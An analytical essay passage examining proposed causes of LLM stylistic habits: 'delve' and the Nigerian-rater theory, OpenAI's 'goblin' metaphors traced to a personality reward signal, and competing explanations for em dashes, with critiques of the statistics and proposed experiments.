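Chooi's fourfold difference rests on five occurrences in the Nigerian text, against 22 in the American sample. A single writer fond of the word could account for most of the five. Chooi counted pairs of neighbouring words, so he may have counted one use of "delve" twice, once with the word before it and once with the word after. As Chooi acknowledges, the two collections may also differ in subject and genre, and "delve into" is more likely to appear in a formal essay than in a short story.

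Ugwuanyi's source, the News on the Web corpus, is far larger, with billions of words. In it, "delve into" stayed between 1.47 and 1.69 uses per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.68 in 2023, when journalists had ChatGPT. Ugwuanyi doesn't say whether the ranking of countries excludes the later years. If it includes them, some countries may rank high because their journalists used ChatGPT more. Limiting the ranking to text from before December 2022 would solve this.

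Ugwuanyi concludes that corpus evidence doesn't support Hern's claim. That conclusion is too strong, because Hern compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and Nigeria could use the word more than either and still rank below Malaysia. Business writing may also differ from news. But the ranking weakens the link to Nigeria in particular. If Indians use "delve into" as much as Nigerians or more, Indian raters could equally have introduced it. Half of the InstructGPT raters who gave their nationality came from Bangladesh, the Philippines or India, though Ugwuanyi gives no usage figures for the first two.

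### More than imitation

Even if "delve" is four times as common in Nigerian English, imitation of that dialect can't explain how often ChatGPT used the word. "Delve", "delves" and "delved" together appeared 209 times per million words in the abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote for Juzek and Ward, while Chooi's figure for Nigerian English is about 12 per million. Imitation of scientific writing doesn't explain the difference either, since the three words appeared only about 1.5 times per million in PubMed abstracts written by people.

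This is a problem for Hern's version in particular. If Nigerians had written every example for supervised fine-tuning, and used "delve" as often as the writers in Chooi's corpus, the model's rate should have ended up near 12 per million. Preference training can push the rate much higher, so Willison's version fits the numbers better.

The habit also changed quickly. Juzek and Ward gave the same summaries to GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model. It used the three forms of "delve" 80% less than ChatGPT-3.5 had, but it used "underscore", "underscores" and "underscoring" about 31 times as much. They suggest that the difference could come from their method, deliberate changes by OpenAI or raters who were tired of "delve". A change of raters could also explain it. Anyone who attributes ChatGPT-3.5's frequent use of "delve" to Nigerian English also has to explain why the newer model uses "underscore"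 so much more.

### Llama before and after Remotasks left Nigeria

Chooi used the closure of Remotasks as a natural experiment. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, while Nigerians still had access to the platform, and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, four months after they lost it. If Nigerians helped train the chat version of Llama 2 but not the chat version of Llama 3.1, only Llama 2 should show traces of their English. Chooi skipped Llama 3 because it came out barely a month after the closure, so Nigerians might still have worked on it.

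Their work on Llama 2 is inferred. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, because AI companies used it widely and Meta later bought 49% of it. Even if Meta did, Scale AI might have given the work to people in other countries.

Chooi had the base and chat versions of both models answer questions from two standard test sets. The next step was to count every bigram (pair of neighbouring words) in their answers and compare the frequencies with those in the Nigerian and American text. The measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance:

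distance(P, Q) = √( ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M) )

P and Q are the bigram frequencies of two texts, M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the divergence from the KL penalty, computed with base-2 logarithms. The distance is zero if the texts use every bigram equally often and one if they share no bigrams.

| Model | Distance to Nigerian English | Distance to US English | US minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
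| Llama 2 base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

A larger number in the last column means that a model is relatively closer to Nigerian English. The number rose by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and fell by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1, which Chooi describes as Llama 2 moving toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 moving away from it. But training moved Llama 2 away from both varieties. Its number rose because its distance from US English grew more (by 0.0066) than its distance from Nigerian English (by 0.0033).

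The measure may not be picking up dialect at all. Both base models were already closer to the Nigerian text than to the American before any rater had influenced them, even though Chooi describes the web text they were pretrained on as mostly American. The most likely reason is genre, since the Nigerian collection may contain more of the kind of prose that models write. Much of each distance also seems to come from the small size of the samples, because the two base models are 0.61 apart even though Chooi treats them as similar in style. Changes of a few thousandths are therefore hard to interpret, and Chooi's table gives no margins of error.

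The models also differ in size, with 13 billion parameters in Llama 2 and eight billion in Llama 3.1. Meta used RLHF for Llama 2 and DPO for Llama 3.1, and may have fine-tuned them on different kinds of examples. Chooi names the choice of examples as a limitation and suggests repeating the test with the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

### "It is" and "it's"

Chooi then looked for the bigrams behind the result, using three scores based on each bigram's share of a text:

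Nigerian score = share in Nigerian text − share in US text

Llama 2 score = (Llama 2 chat − Llama 2 base) − (Llama 3.1 Instruct − Llama 3.1 base)

divergence = Nigerian score × Llama 2 score

The bigrams "it is" and "is not" were among the highest-scoring on the Nigerian side, and "it's a" and "it's not" were among the highest-scoring on the American side. Chooi concludes that Llama 2 came to use fewer contractions, as Nigerian writers tend to, while Llama 3.1 came to use more. In Nigeria, most people learn English at school, and formal English is a sign of education.

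The score can't show which model changed. Suppose that for every 10,000 bigrams, training adds ten uses of "it is" to Llama 2 and removes five from Llama 3.1. The Llama 2 score is 10 − (−5) = 15. It would also be 15 if Llama 2 stayed the same and Llama 3.1 lost 15. Counting contractions in each model before and after training would show how much each one changed.

The rest of the list also points to formality in general. The other bigrams on the Nigerian side include "of the", "such as" and "should be", while the American side has "i was", "and then" and "trying to". The two sides seem to differ as an essay differs from a story. Chooi replies that if training simply made models more formal, Llama 3.1 should have become more formal too. But Meta could have deliberately made its newer model more conversational without changing who rated the answers.

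Nigerian writing isn't uniformly formal either. Chooi cites a 2018 study in which 87% of students surveyed at a Nigerian university used contractions in their writing. Chooi argues that researchers would not have run such a survey unless contractions still carried a stigma. That may be true, but the students are probably closer in age to online raters than the average Nigerian author is.

The counts for "delve" itself favour Hern's theory even less:

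| Model | Bigrams with "delve" | Per million bigrams |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 1 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2 chat | 7 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 2 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 12 | 49.2 |

The word became eight times as common in Llama 2 and six times as common in Llama 3.1. The larger increase in Llama 2 fits the theory, but one more occurrence in the Llama 2 base model's answers would have cut it to fourfold. Chooi declines to draw a conclusion from such small numbers. Llama 3.1 Instruct, which supposedly had no Nigerian raters, used "delve" the most. If Chooi is right about who trained it, a model can acquire the habit without Nigerian raters. This doesn't refute the theory, because Llama 3.1 Instruct could have learned the word from web pages or from training examples written by earlier assistants.

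### How strong the preference would have to be

No published experiment has tested the remaining claim, that Nigerian raters chose answers with "delve" more often than others would have. Of Juzek and Ward's two rater experiments, one used participants in India and the other excluded the word. People who often use a word also don't necessarily prefer answers that contain it. A Nigerian lawyer might write "delve" every day and still choose between two answers purely on their accuracy.

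The formula for the ideal optimum of preference training gives an idea of the preference required. For an eightfold increase like Llama 2's, raters as a whole would have to choose the answer with "delve" 55.2% of the time at β = 0.1, or 52.1% at β = 0.04. If everyone else was indifferent to the word, Nigerians would have to make up the difference:

| Nigerian share of comparisons | Choose "delve", at β = 0.1 | Choose "delve", at β = 0.04 |
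|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 54% |
| 20% | 76% | 60% |
| 10% | impossible | 71% |

A small group of Nigerian raters would thus need a very strong preference. A weaker one could be enough, though, because reward models sometimes exaggerate what raters prefer, as they did with length.

The reward model would also have had few examples of "delve" to learn from. InstructGPT's raters ranked 130,000 to 300,000 answers to about 33,000 training prompts. If those answers averaged 100 words and contained "delve" as often as the Llama 2 base model's, the word would have appeared only about 50 to 120 times. Zhang and colleagues' reward model learned to prefer lists from about 100 pairs, but the answers in each pair differed only in their use of lists, whereas real answers with and without "delve" differ in dozens of ways. Raters are more likely to have taught the model a general preference for formal,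 scholarly prose, which would have favoured "delve" along with many other words.

### Haste, age and schooling

If raters preferred formal prose in general, the cause may have nothing to do with their nationality. Juzek and Ward suspect haste, since companies often get feedback from underpaid workers who are short of time and may judge a text by its impressive words. Hurried raters in Manila or Ohio might do the same as those in Lagos. Juzek and Ward also doubt that many raters judged scientific abstracts. They think it more likely that raters judged academic writing of all kinds and that their preferences carried over into science.

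Raters' age may also affect how they judge "delve", though it is unclear in which direction. Of the 19 people in OpenAI's survey, 14 were under 35. Younger raters might be more comfortable with informal English and so less likely to prefer "delve". Since 2024 they may also be more likely to recognize the word as a sign of AI. If raters in one country were younger than those in another, researchers could mistake either effect for a difference in dialect.

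Schooling is the explanation that best fits the available evidence. One person replied to Graham that people who grow up where English isn't the spoken language often use "written-first" words, because they learned English that way. Elnathan John, a Nigerian, wrote that teachers had flogged many pupils for speaking their own languages in school. Someone with that education may well regard formal vocabulary as simply correct. But many people in India, Malaysia and Hong Kong, where Ugwuanyi found "delve into" most common, are also taught in English. University may have a similar effect anywhere, and 17 of OpenAI's 19 respondents had a degree.

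Instructions to raters could have weakened the influence of their dialects. Ugwuanyi cites a study of data workers in six countries, including Nigeria, Kenya and India, who felt constrained by strict quality rules based on Western norms. He thinks their own English still inevitably influences the data, but acknowledges that the influence may not yet be significant.

### An accusation against African writers

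Ugwuanyi also objects, separately from the statistics, that the story presents African English as a contaminant. Aggarwal wrote of Nigerian "linguistic quirks" seeping into ChatGPT and asked readers whether they had toned down its "flowery" output. Ugwuanyi notes that critics singled out "delve" even though it came only ninth in one list of ChatGPT's most common words and 36th in another. He attributes this to ideology, arguing that people linked the word to a group whose English they already thought of as deviant. There may also be a simpler reason, since Graham's post had made the word famous.

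Ugwuanyi's harshest criticism is of Hern, who called it "the final indignity" that if AI sounds like African English, African English now sounds like AI. Ugwuanyi takes this to mean that it is disgraceful for a machine to sound African. It can also mean that African workers, who trained the systems for low pay, now have to hear that their own prose sounds artificial, which seems closer to Hern's point. But a reader who remembers only that "delve" is African and a sign of AI will come away with the prejudice Ugwuanyi describes.

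At the rates Chooi counted, a 300-word email written by a person has about a 1 in 270 chance of containing "delve" in Nigeria and 1 in 1,060 in the United States. For an email of that length by Llama 3.1 Instruct, the chance is about 1 in 68. If half of all emails came from such a model and a recipient treated every "delve" as proof of AI writing, about 6% of the accusations against Americans would be false, and about 20% of those against Nigerians. The counts are very small, so these figures are only illustrative, but a larger share of accusations would be false wherever people use the word more.

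Chooi raises a similar concern about AI-writing detectors. Earlier research found that they wrongly flag non-native writers more often than native ones, and Chooi suggests this may be partly because models have come to write like their raters. The Llama results only weakly support this, since the chat version of Llama 2 was further from the Nigerian text than its base model was.

### The same pairs in several countries

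A direct test would give the same preference pairs to groups of raters in, for example, Nigeria, Kenya, India, the Philippines, Britain and the United States. The groups would be matched for age, education and rating experience, and would receive the same instructions and pay. The two answers in each pair would differ only in a word or two, such as "delve into" versus "look into". Because every group would judge the same pairs, an awkward sentence would affect them all equally. Distinguishing a 55% preference for a word in one country from a 50% preference in another would take about 1,600 ratings from each country, spread over several hundred pairs.

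The results should separate the explanations. If only Nigerians favoured "delve", Hern's theory would gain strong support. If schooling is the cause, people should favour the word in every country where they learn English mainly in class, and Nigerians who grew up speaking English at home should favour it less. To test for haste, the researchers could give half of each group a strict time limit. If haste is the cause, the limit should strengthen the preference in every country.

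The main obstacle is that many raters now associate "delve" with ChatGPT. The researchers could add formal words that are more common in Nigerian English but have not become famous. OpenAI could avoid the problem by counting how often raters in each country chose the answer with "delve" in comparisons it collected before ChatGPT's release. This would also show who the raters were.

Chooi suggests easier tests that use existing corpora. Kenyans lost access to Remotasks at the same time as Nigerians, but Filipinos did not. If this loss of access explains the difference between the two Llama models, a comparison with Kenyan English should show the same pattern, and one with Philippine English should not. New Zealand English could serve as a control, since few raters are likely to come from there.

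To show that training passes on a dialect, Chooi proposes starting with identical base models, giving them the same supervised fine-tuning, and then training each on feedback from a different English-speaking population. Researchers could then count "delve" in each model's answers, and only the raters' choices would explain any difference.

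## Goblin metaphors and em dashes as habits with other proposed causes

Most explanations for "delve" start with the people who trained ChatGPT, but two other habits may have different causes. In April 2026 OpenAI traced its models' frequent goblin metaphors to a single reward signal, without mentioning human raters. Raters' taste is only one of several proposed causes of the models' use of the em dash (—), the long dash that writers use in place of a comma, colon or brackets.

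### A habit concentrated in one personality

Users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company then checked the model for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming at the time. The words usually appeared in metaphors, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", an example in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

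With GPT-5.4 the words became more common again, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Many of them came from users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Choosing it adds hidden instructions to the conversation, which tell the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives

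Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342
ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

A Nerdy response therefore contained on average about 78 times as many goblins as any other response.

OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. That argument is weak by itself, because instructions to be playful could bring out goblin metaphors wherever the model had learned them, and OpenAI accepts that the instructions explain part of the pattern. The training process provided stronger evidence.

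### What the reward favoured

OpenAI suspected that the goblin metaphors came from the stage of training that teaches its models to follow a chosen personality. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

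Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins just appeared in tasks where every answer scored well. But 76.2% is a share of datasets, and OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference in reward. The percentage requires at least 21 datasets, with goblin answers scoring higher in 16 of them. If those 21 datasets were independent and goblins had no effect on the reward, goblin answers would score higher in 16 or more about 1.3% of the time, so the reward probably did favour them.

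The audit also doesn't show that the reward depended on the word itself. The reward was supposed to favour playful writing, and an answer that compares an oven to a goblin is probably playful in other ways. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblins" with "monsters" in the same answers and scoring them again. The difference may not matter much for the trained model, since training can make a word more common just because it tends to appear in high-scoring answers.

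### Goblins without the personality

The reward had never scored responses without the Nerdy personality, yet about a third of the mentions came from them. To find out why, OpenAI tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. As mentions rose in answers given with the instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers given without them. For instance, if the rate with the instructions rose from 30 to 60 per 1,000 answers, the rate without them might have risen from one to almost two.

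A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely after one set of instructions can make it more likely after others. If the adjustment adds the same amount to the word's log-odds everywhere, a rare word becomes more common by the same factor everywhere, which is close to what OpenAI observed. The formula for the ideal optimum of preference training doesn't predict this spread. It treats each prompt separately, so a reward given only for Nerdy answers should change only Nerdy answers.

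OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. Another reward in the same training could also have favoured goblins in ordinary answers. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

### A loop through model-written examples

A rewarded habit can also spread when a developer fine-tunes a model on an earlier model's answers. In the loop OpenAI describes, playful answers receive higher rewards, and some of them mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, some of its answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model uses the word even more often.

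Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and a round of reward training triples that rate. If the developer fine-tunes the next model on the new answers, that model may start at three in 1,000, and a second round with the same reward would raise the rate to nine. If the developer then drops the reward but fine-tunes another model on the latest answers, that model may still start at nine. Ending the habit therefore requires changing the data as well as the reward.

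OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as overused, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, but the model used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had, so the habit no longer depended on the setting where it began. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the reward, which may still have been part of GPT-5.5's training.

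OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Those two changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI gave the model an extra instruction in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the full instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and "other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that lets users delete the instruction.

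Reward models might pass a style from one generation of language models to the next in a less visible way. *One Bias After Another* tested whether they favour text to which a particular language model assigns a higher probability than other models do. On average, this accounted for about 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers, but for some language models the figure was 4% to 16%. These models belong to the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which supply many of the answers in public preference data. A familiar style could therefore raise an answer's score even if no rater cared about that style.

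### Who produced the reward signal?

OpenAI does not say how it built the Nerdy reward. It might have trained a reward model on people's choices, or had a model grade answers against a description of the personality. Mother Jones writes that playful answers did better in rankings by "human evaluators", but OpenAI's post contains nothing about such rankings.

Others also guessed that raters were the cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought a couple of raters "must have been really into it", and Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who half hoped the raters "just love goblins". Either could be right. But if a model judge applied a written description, the habit came from the staff who wrote the description and from how the judge interpreted nerdy playfulness, and raters may never have compared answers about goblins. InstructGPT's excessive hedging may also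 have come from written guidelines.

This account also comes from OpenAI itself, though it is much more detailed than the company's 2022 remark about length. Outsiders can check some of it by counting words. Arena, where OpenAI's instruction to suppress such words does not apply, has plotted how often successive GPT models use "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll". But no one outside OpenAI can examine the reward or repeat the audit.

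### Em dashes as leftover Markdown

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) traces em dashes to the text that base models learn from. Much of the well-organized writing on the web comes from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where people write in Markdown. Markdown uses hyphens for list items and section breaks, so a model could learn that dashes separate units of meaning. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops headings and lists but may keep em dashes, because they are also ordinary punctuation. Preference training then strengthens or weakens the habit, depending on the developer.

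Freeburg presents this as an addition to the rater explanation. Raters may have favoured em dashes, but they could do so only because the model already used them. The weak point is that the em dash has no function in Markdown, as Freeburg acknowledges, so a model would have to apply what it had learned about hyphens to a different character.

To test the idea, Freeburg asked twelve models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics (three for Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model wrote one set freely. For the other set, Freeburg told the models to write flowing prose paragraphs without Markdown, headers, bullet points, bold text or lists. The table gives frequencies per 1,000 words and counts headings, list items and bold phrases as "Markdown features".

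| Model | Em dashes, free | Em dashes, Markdown forbidden | Markdown features, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | 6.15 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 | 5.36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
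| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When Markdown was forbidden, every model stopped using it except Claude Haiku 3.5, which kept a few Markdown features. Some models also almost stopped using em dashes, while others used them about as often as before. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Even GPT-4.1's rate is within that range, so a count of em dashes can't show who wrote a particular text.

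Freeburg then repeated the test with four models and added a third version of the prompt that also banned em dashes. Under the ban, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none, while DeepSeek V3 still used 1.57 per 1,000 words and GPT-4.1 used 3.86. When the essays were meant to be 5,000 words long, GPT-4.1's rate under the ban rose to 6.97, or about 65 em dashes in 9,331 words. The Llama models were not part of this test, but they had used no em dashes even without a ban.

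### Does the test point to Markdown?

The test shows that models differ greatly in how often they use em dashes and how well they avoid them on request, but it is much weaker evidence about where the habit came from. In Freeburg's account, models keep using em dashes when Markdown is banned because they treat them as prose. But models would also keep using them if the habit had never had anything to do with Markdown, just as they would keep using question marks. Freeburg argues that other marks of educated prose, such as semicolons, don't persist under the ban in the same way, but the published counts cover only em dashes and Markdown features.

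The models that dropped their em dashes may provide better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6's em dash rate fell by 98% under a prompt that banned Markdown and asked for "flowing prose", though nobody had told it to avoid em dashes. Perhaps Claude associates them with formatted text, which would fit the theory. But the request for flowing prose might also have discouraged a mark that interrupts a sentence. A prompt with only one of the two requests would show which mattered.

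If Markdown caused the habit, one might also expect the models that use the most Markdown to use the most em dashes. The correlation across the twelve models, calculated from the table, is 0.57, just short of the usual threshold for significance with so few models. Claude Opus 4.6 used many em dashes but little Markdown, while GPT-4o Mini used a lot of Markdown but few em dashes.

Freeburg's comparison of the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B supports the theory less than the paper suggests. The base version used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the Instruct version used none in 9,241. Freeburg takes the four as a sign that pretraining had created a tendency to use them. But any model trained on ordinary English would produce a few, and the base model's rate of 0.49 per 1,000 words was less than a sixth of the human essayists' rate. If anything, the later training reduced em dash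 use, although Meta's later training made words such as "underscore" much more common in another Llama model.

Freeburg uses "RLHF" to explain the differences between companies, but acknowledges that the term is shorthand for everything a developer does after pretraining, including the choice of fine-tuning examples. The theory is also hard to refute, because preference training can explain a high rate of em dashes by having amplified the tendency and a low rate by having suppressed it. As Freeburg suggests, a stronger test would use a model trained on text with little Markdown, such as books or transcripts of speech. If its base version used as many em dashes as other base models, Markdown would be an unlikely cause.

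### Old novels and short sentences

Goedecke and others instead attribute the habit to older printed books in the training text. In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke notes that GPT-3.5 did not have the habit, while GPT-4o used about ten times as many em dashes. Between those releases, AI companies were looking for more high-quality text, and court filings show that Anthropic began scanning printed books in February 2024. Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar and that the scanned books were older than the pirated ones used before. Dashes were most common in English around 1860, at about 0.35% of the word count, compared with 0.25% to 0.275% in recent decades.

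The numbers don't fit this explanation well. At the 1860 peak, writers used about 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, only about a third more than today and a third of GPT-4.1's rate. Even a model trained only on books from 1860 should not use ten times as many as its predecessor. Some novels come closer to GPT-4.1's rate. 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* gives one dash for every 129 words of Moby-Dick (7.8 per 1,000) and one for every 90 words of Jane Eyre (11.1 per 1,000). But a model that learned its punctuation from such novels would presumably have learned other things too, and Goedecke wonders why AI prose doesn't read more like Moby-Dick. He calls his explanation largely speculation.

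The tenfold increase may also reflect how few em dashes GPT-3.5 used as much as how many GPT-4o used. If GPT-4o's rate was near the 4.12 that Freeburg measured, GPT-3.5's was around 0.4, well below the human average and close to the Llama base model's rate. Any explanation of the increase would then also need to cover why GPT-3.5 used so few.

The timing is also a problem for the other theories. The web was already full of Markdown when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, and raters had already shaped ChatGPT. Markdown or raters could explain the change only if the text or the raters were different in some way by 2024.

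According to Lamba's *The Optionality Trap*, Maria Sukhareva has argued that em dashes save tokens because removing one often makes the sentence longer. Goedecke replies that a comma is often just as short and that a model could save tokens simply by waffling less. Preference training also made answers longer in most of the experiments on length, so a general reward for brevity is an unlikely cause.

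Newer models may now be learning to use em dashes from text that assistants helped to write, whatever started the habit. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, examined 69,632 medical preprints from medRxiv. Before ChatGPT's release, 4.2% of their discussion sections contained an em dash. The share stayed near 4% through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. Acknowledgments and data statements, which authors have less reason to polish with an assistant, showed essentially no increase. The delay fits Goedecke's observation that GPT-3.5 rarely used em dashes, though it could also mean researchers were slow to adopt assistants. Czuma did not test what causes the models' habit.

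### Do raters like em dashes?

The main evidence that people's preferences contributed to the em dash habit is a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on Theo Von's podcast. 99% Invisible quotes him as saying that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes", and that there were now too many. Altman was talking about users, who may have different tastes from paid raters, and didn't explain how OpenAI knew what they liked. He also described a decision by the team responsible for the model's personality, whereas em dashes would be comparable to the growth in length only if a reward model had picked up the preference without anyone noticing.

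The programme casts doubt on whether Altman told the whole story, and later events give that doubt some support. If OpenAI had deliberately added em dashes, one might expect it to know how to remove them. Yet according to heise online's *Sam Altman*, the company had known about the problem but couldn't solve it. In November 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would finally avoid em dashes if users asked it to in their custom instructions, but it went on using them otherwise.

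Freeburg also assumes that raters like em dashes, reasoning that many raters have technical backgrounds and that text with em dashes seems precise and well organized. The paper presents no ratings to support this. Goedecke thinks raters may find em dashes conversational, but can't say what evidence would settle the question.

He checked whether the dashes could come from African raters' English, as some people believe "delve" did. In a collection of Nigerian text, em dashes amounted to 0.022% of the words, less than a tenth of the general rate. That makes imitation of Nigerian English unlikely, but part of the difference may come from how the text was typed or stored. StatsChat (2025) points out that some people type hyphens in place of em dashes because a standard English keyboard has no em dash key. Databases can also change punctuation. Czuma found that PubMed preserved typographic marks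 in only about 0.6% of abstracts, and an early search there returned no em dashes.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether raters prefer answers with em dashes. Reward models disagreed even about exclamation marks when Zhang and colleagues added and removed them, so results for other punctuation don't answer the question. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides a suitable method for testing it. The paper isolates one stylistic feature at a time and compares people's choices with those of reward models trained to predict them. Across the features it tested, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, so a reward model's preference for em dashes would not by itself show that people share it.

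Researchers could apply the method by replacing the em dashes in a set of answers with commas, colons or full stops and changing nothing else. But many people now recognize em dashes, like "delve", as a sign of AI, which could affect how they rate the answers. It would be cheaper and safer to start by counting em dashes in the preferred and rejected answers that developers collected in 2023 and early 2024.
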